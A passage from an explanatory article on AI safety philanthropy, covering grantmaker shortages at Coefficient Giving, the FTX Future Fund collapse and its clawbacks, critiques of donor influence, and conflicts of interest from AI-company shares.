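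Coefficient's staff say the field needs people to investigate grants more than it needs money. A billion dollars divided among the 43 people on its AI teams comes to $23 million each. The staff think a new colleague could plausibly direct more than $100 million in the first year. They say they often hire fewer people in a round than they wanted, and in May they extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

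In the Asterisk conversation, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said that in his experience rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually have only two of the three. He advised the OpenAI Foundation not to be afraid of hiring.

Almost all the evidence for a shortage comes from the organisation that is hiring, and it also fits other explanations, such as funders rejecting too much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, often to groups that Coefficient also likes. A commenter who has been one of these evaluators argued that either the work is easy, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or it is so hard that the fund's grants do harm and the fund should stop making them.

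Coefficient's staff answered that the two organisations do different work. The fund mostly responds to applications. Coefficient increasingly looks for a gap, designs an organisation to fill it and recruits a founder, which takes far more time per dollar. This is a good answer for new organisations but a weaker one for established organisations whose renewals are waiting in a queue, because temporary evaluators could help with those.

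Another explanation is that Coefficient looks for staff and projects in too few places. A staff member said that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. A colleague disagreed and named four people hired soon after university who had directed large sums in grants within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been at Harvard or Oxford. By 15 October, according to Manifund, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, so people who wanted to become grantmakers there could do little more than send a general expression of interest. Coefficient may have filled its vacancies, or it may lack managers, since its staff say they can train only so many beginners at once.

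Coefficient Giving has at least widened its search for projects with *Project Tailwind* (2026), an open call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Manifund lists funding from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. Coefficient's staff will still have to investigate all the applicants, but if these include strong founders Coefficient had never heard of, its earlier search was too narrow.

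### Do research-minded funders neglect advocacy?

The backgrounds of grantmakers may also affect which work they fund. In 2025 a critic who had run an advocacy group in Washington estimated that American AI policy had three researchers for every advocate. On the grantmaking teams, people with an academic outlook outnumbered political advocates four to one. The critic didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. Grantmakers may find a research proposal easier to assess, or know and like the people who wrote it.

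The critic said this had gone uncorrected for lack of written rules. In five years of running competitions for homelessness grants, the critic had scored every application against published criteria, so anyone could see why one project had beaten another. A housing project, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for signing clients up for health insurance. The critic found no such scoring at the five largest AI safety funders, and almost nobody on their AI teams who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. The critic sent the funders a draft before publishing, and says that none of their corrections changed the main point.

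There are good objections to copying the homelessness rules. A home is obviously worth counting, but a score for meetings with lawmakers would rank a group that held 100 pointless meetings above one that changed a clause in a bill. Reich warned that demanding measurable results within a year discourages the risky, long-term work that philanthropy is best placed to fund. The critic had a personal interest, having depended on these funders, and classifying people as academic or political involves a lot of judgement.

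But the proposal would let grantmakers overrule the points score if they explained why in writing. An advocacy group could learn from even a one-page list of criteria what a funder expects for $2 million, and outsiders could see whether the funder expects less of researchers.

### When the donor fails: the FTX Future Fund

Donors usually evaluate grantees, but grantees sometimes need to evaluate donors too, and the FTX Future Fund is the clearest example. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes.

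In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and it couldn't pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had received all their money, some had received part of it, and some had hired people expecting money that they had only been promised.

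Recipients who had already been paid by FTX then faced demands to return the money. In an American bankruptcy, those managing the bankrupt company can try to recover payments made before the filing, often going back two years or more. Gifts are especially open to recovery because the company got nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Lawyers for the bankrupt FTX also went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

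A grantee can lose the use of money that is still in its account. Suppose a group received $600,000 in May 2022 for two years' work and had spent $200,000 by November. If it stops spending, it has to lay people off, but if it carries on and the estate later demands the whole grant back, it owes $600,000 that it no longer has. Many grantees held on to unspent money while they waited to learn whether they would have to return it.

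Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new grants for the long-term future, invited stranded grantees to apply for help, and set a higher standard when it resumed. Some groups built up reserves and looked for more funders. These are sensible precautions. A small charity could hardly have discovered the fraud at FTX, which professional investors had missed, but it could control how much of its budget came from one source and whether it hired before the money arrived.

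The field still depends on a few volatile fortunes. Berger estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have roughly $400 billion in assets that they might give away, but stresses that this figure depends on the value of two companies. The Next Web likewise points out that gifts from founders, employees and the companies themselves all come from the same few businesses. A fall in share prices could cut many budgets at once, though unlike the fraud at FTX, it wouldn't lead to demands for repayment.

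### Should a few donors have this much influence?

Reich's objection to large-scale philanthropy applies even if every grant succeeds. A rich person who turns private wealth into public influence is exercising power, and citizens of a democracy should respond to power with scrutiny more than gratitude. Taxpayers also help pay for the donations. When the couple in the earlier example gave shares worth $1 million to charity, the gift cost them $444,550. The government gave up the other $555,450 in tax, with no say in which charity got the money.

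Reich doesn't want to abolish such giving, because he thinks foundations can pay for long experiments that governments and markets won't risk, then ask voters or legislators to adopt whatever works. He also recommends organisations like Coefficient to donors who don't want to hire their own staff. He sees more danger when philanthropists try to change public policy directly, which is what many AI safety grants are for.

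Berger sees a billionaire's giving as the same kind of act as a household's, since both donors are trying to improve the world as they understand it, and he thinks Reich's standard leaves too little room for personal freedom. He also argues that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them, such as children who need a malaria vaccine and people who would move to a city if it built more housing. Supporters of AI safety can make the same argument about future generations.

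Reich replied that having a vision of the good doesn't entitle anyone to tax relief and limited accountability while pursuing it. But he accepted that his theory concerns citizens of one democracy and doesn't transfer easily to global giving. That concession weakens his objection to malaria grants more than to AI policy grants, because Congress and American voters can decide how to regulate companies in California. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger defends philanthropy's role in AI policy by arguing that government is slow and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

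A dispute in Washington illustrates Reich's concern. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative dangers and away from present harms, or towards licensing rules that suit the biggest companies. Defenders answered that the fellows work for the offices that host them, and that scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships for decades.

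Congress lacks technical staff, and a fellow can't make a senator vote for anything. But when one donor pays for the researchers who propose a rule, the advocates who promote it and the fellows who explain it to lawmakers, a congressional office may think it has heard three independent opinions. Disclosing who pays a fellow's salary would help lawmakers judge the advice.

### Do the funders all think alike?

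Campos and Schiff report a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they trace partly to the rationalist community's influence. Funders who share friends, blogs and assumptions may all make the same mistake. Donors also fund some of the publications that examine them. Coefficient funds Asterisk, which hosted Reich's criticism, and is the main funder of Transformer. Both publications disclose this funding, and Asterisk says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

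The funders disagree about what to do. Jaan Tallinn wants speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, whereas much of Coefficient's money goes to research and training. Berger also expects well under half of the new AI donors' money to follow his organisation's lead. Other foundations are entering the field with different priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. That $100 million a year would be about a twentieth of what the AI safety funders expect to grant in 2026. Humanity AI focuses on AI's effects on daily life rather than extinction, so it is more likely to challenge the established funders' priorities than to replace their grants.

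These differences show that the donors aren't a single bloc. But nearly all of them share some assumptions, such as the belief that advanced AI may arrive soon, and their disagreements give less reason to trust those. A family can test its proposed grants by paying an informed sceptic to argue against them before it decides.

### Who profits from AI?

Some of the wealth behind these grants comes from the companies that the grants are meant to make safer. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) notes that the founders and investors speeding up AI are also spending billions to shape its effects. Funders have mainly tried to keep these financial interests separate from their grantmaking by giving away the shares or refusing the money.

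Coefficient chose the first in October 2026, with its policy of donating shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the charity will receive the shares immediately but can't use them to fund nets for some time, and their value is uncertain. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

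The policy removes the obvious conflict, but a less direct one could remain because Coefficient already gives the charity a lot of money. Suppose Coefficient planned to grant the charity $200 million, and the donated shares then sold for $100 million. If Coefficient cut its grant by $100 million and spent that money elsewhere, it would still gain from the shares. The charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so Coefficient has no need to cut its grants. A public promise not to do so would remove the remaining conflict.

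The policy also applies only to future investments, and only by default. It doesn't cover Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's older stake in Anthropic, which a non-profit now holds. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued that stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February, so the stake is probably worth far more now. The couple can't spend it on themselves, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. They own no part of OpenAI.

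Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving bans its staff from using inside information or trading shares on a restricted list, but exempts index funds. It also encourages them to observe grantees' boards instead of joining them. Rules about shares don't address personal ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei.

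Astralis chose the stricter rule of refusing AI-company money, and it also takes nothing from governments or from political parties active in AI policy. This lets it fund critics of AI companies without risking its own income, but it turns away the field's largest source of new money. As Manifund describes it, the rule depends on who employs the donor, so an outside investor with $50 million of Anthropic shares could apparently still give.

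Charities that seek company money have the strongest interest in the company's growth. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its Public Benefit Fund starts with 5% of the shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and the board can add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If it did so after the first rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, and its stake would be worth 2.1 times its starting value. The fund won't pay for lobbying or politics, but every charity that hopes for a grant from it will be better off if Anthropic grows.

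A pledge to give shares away doesn't remove the conflict either. At the offer price, Anthropic's founders each held shares worth about $20 billion on average, and each would keep about $4 billion of that. A safety law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each founder $400 million and the charities they plan to support another $1.6 billion. Even a founder who cares only about those charities would have a reason to oppose the law, unless it reduced the risk enough to justify the loss. Donors can remove the conflict by selling their shares before funding any work on AI policy, and disclosing any shares they keep lets others take the conflict into account.

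Ordinary donors have the same conflict on a much smaller scale. A couple with $200,000 in an index fund, a quarter of it in companies that depend on AI, would lose $5,000 if those shares fell by a tenth. But their $10,000 gift has almost no chance of deciding whether such a law passes, so they have little to gain by letting their savings influence where they give.
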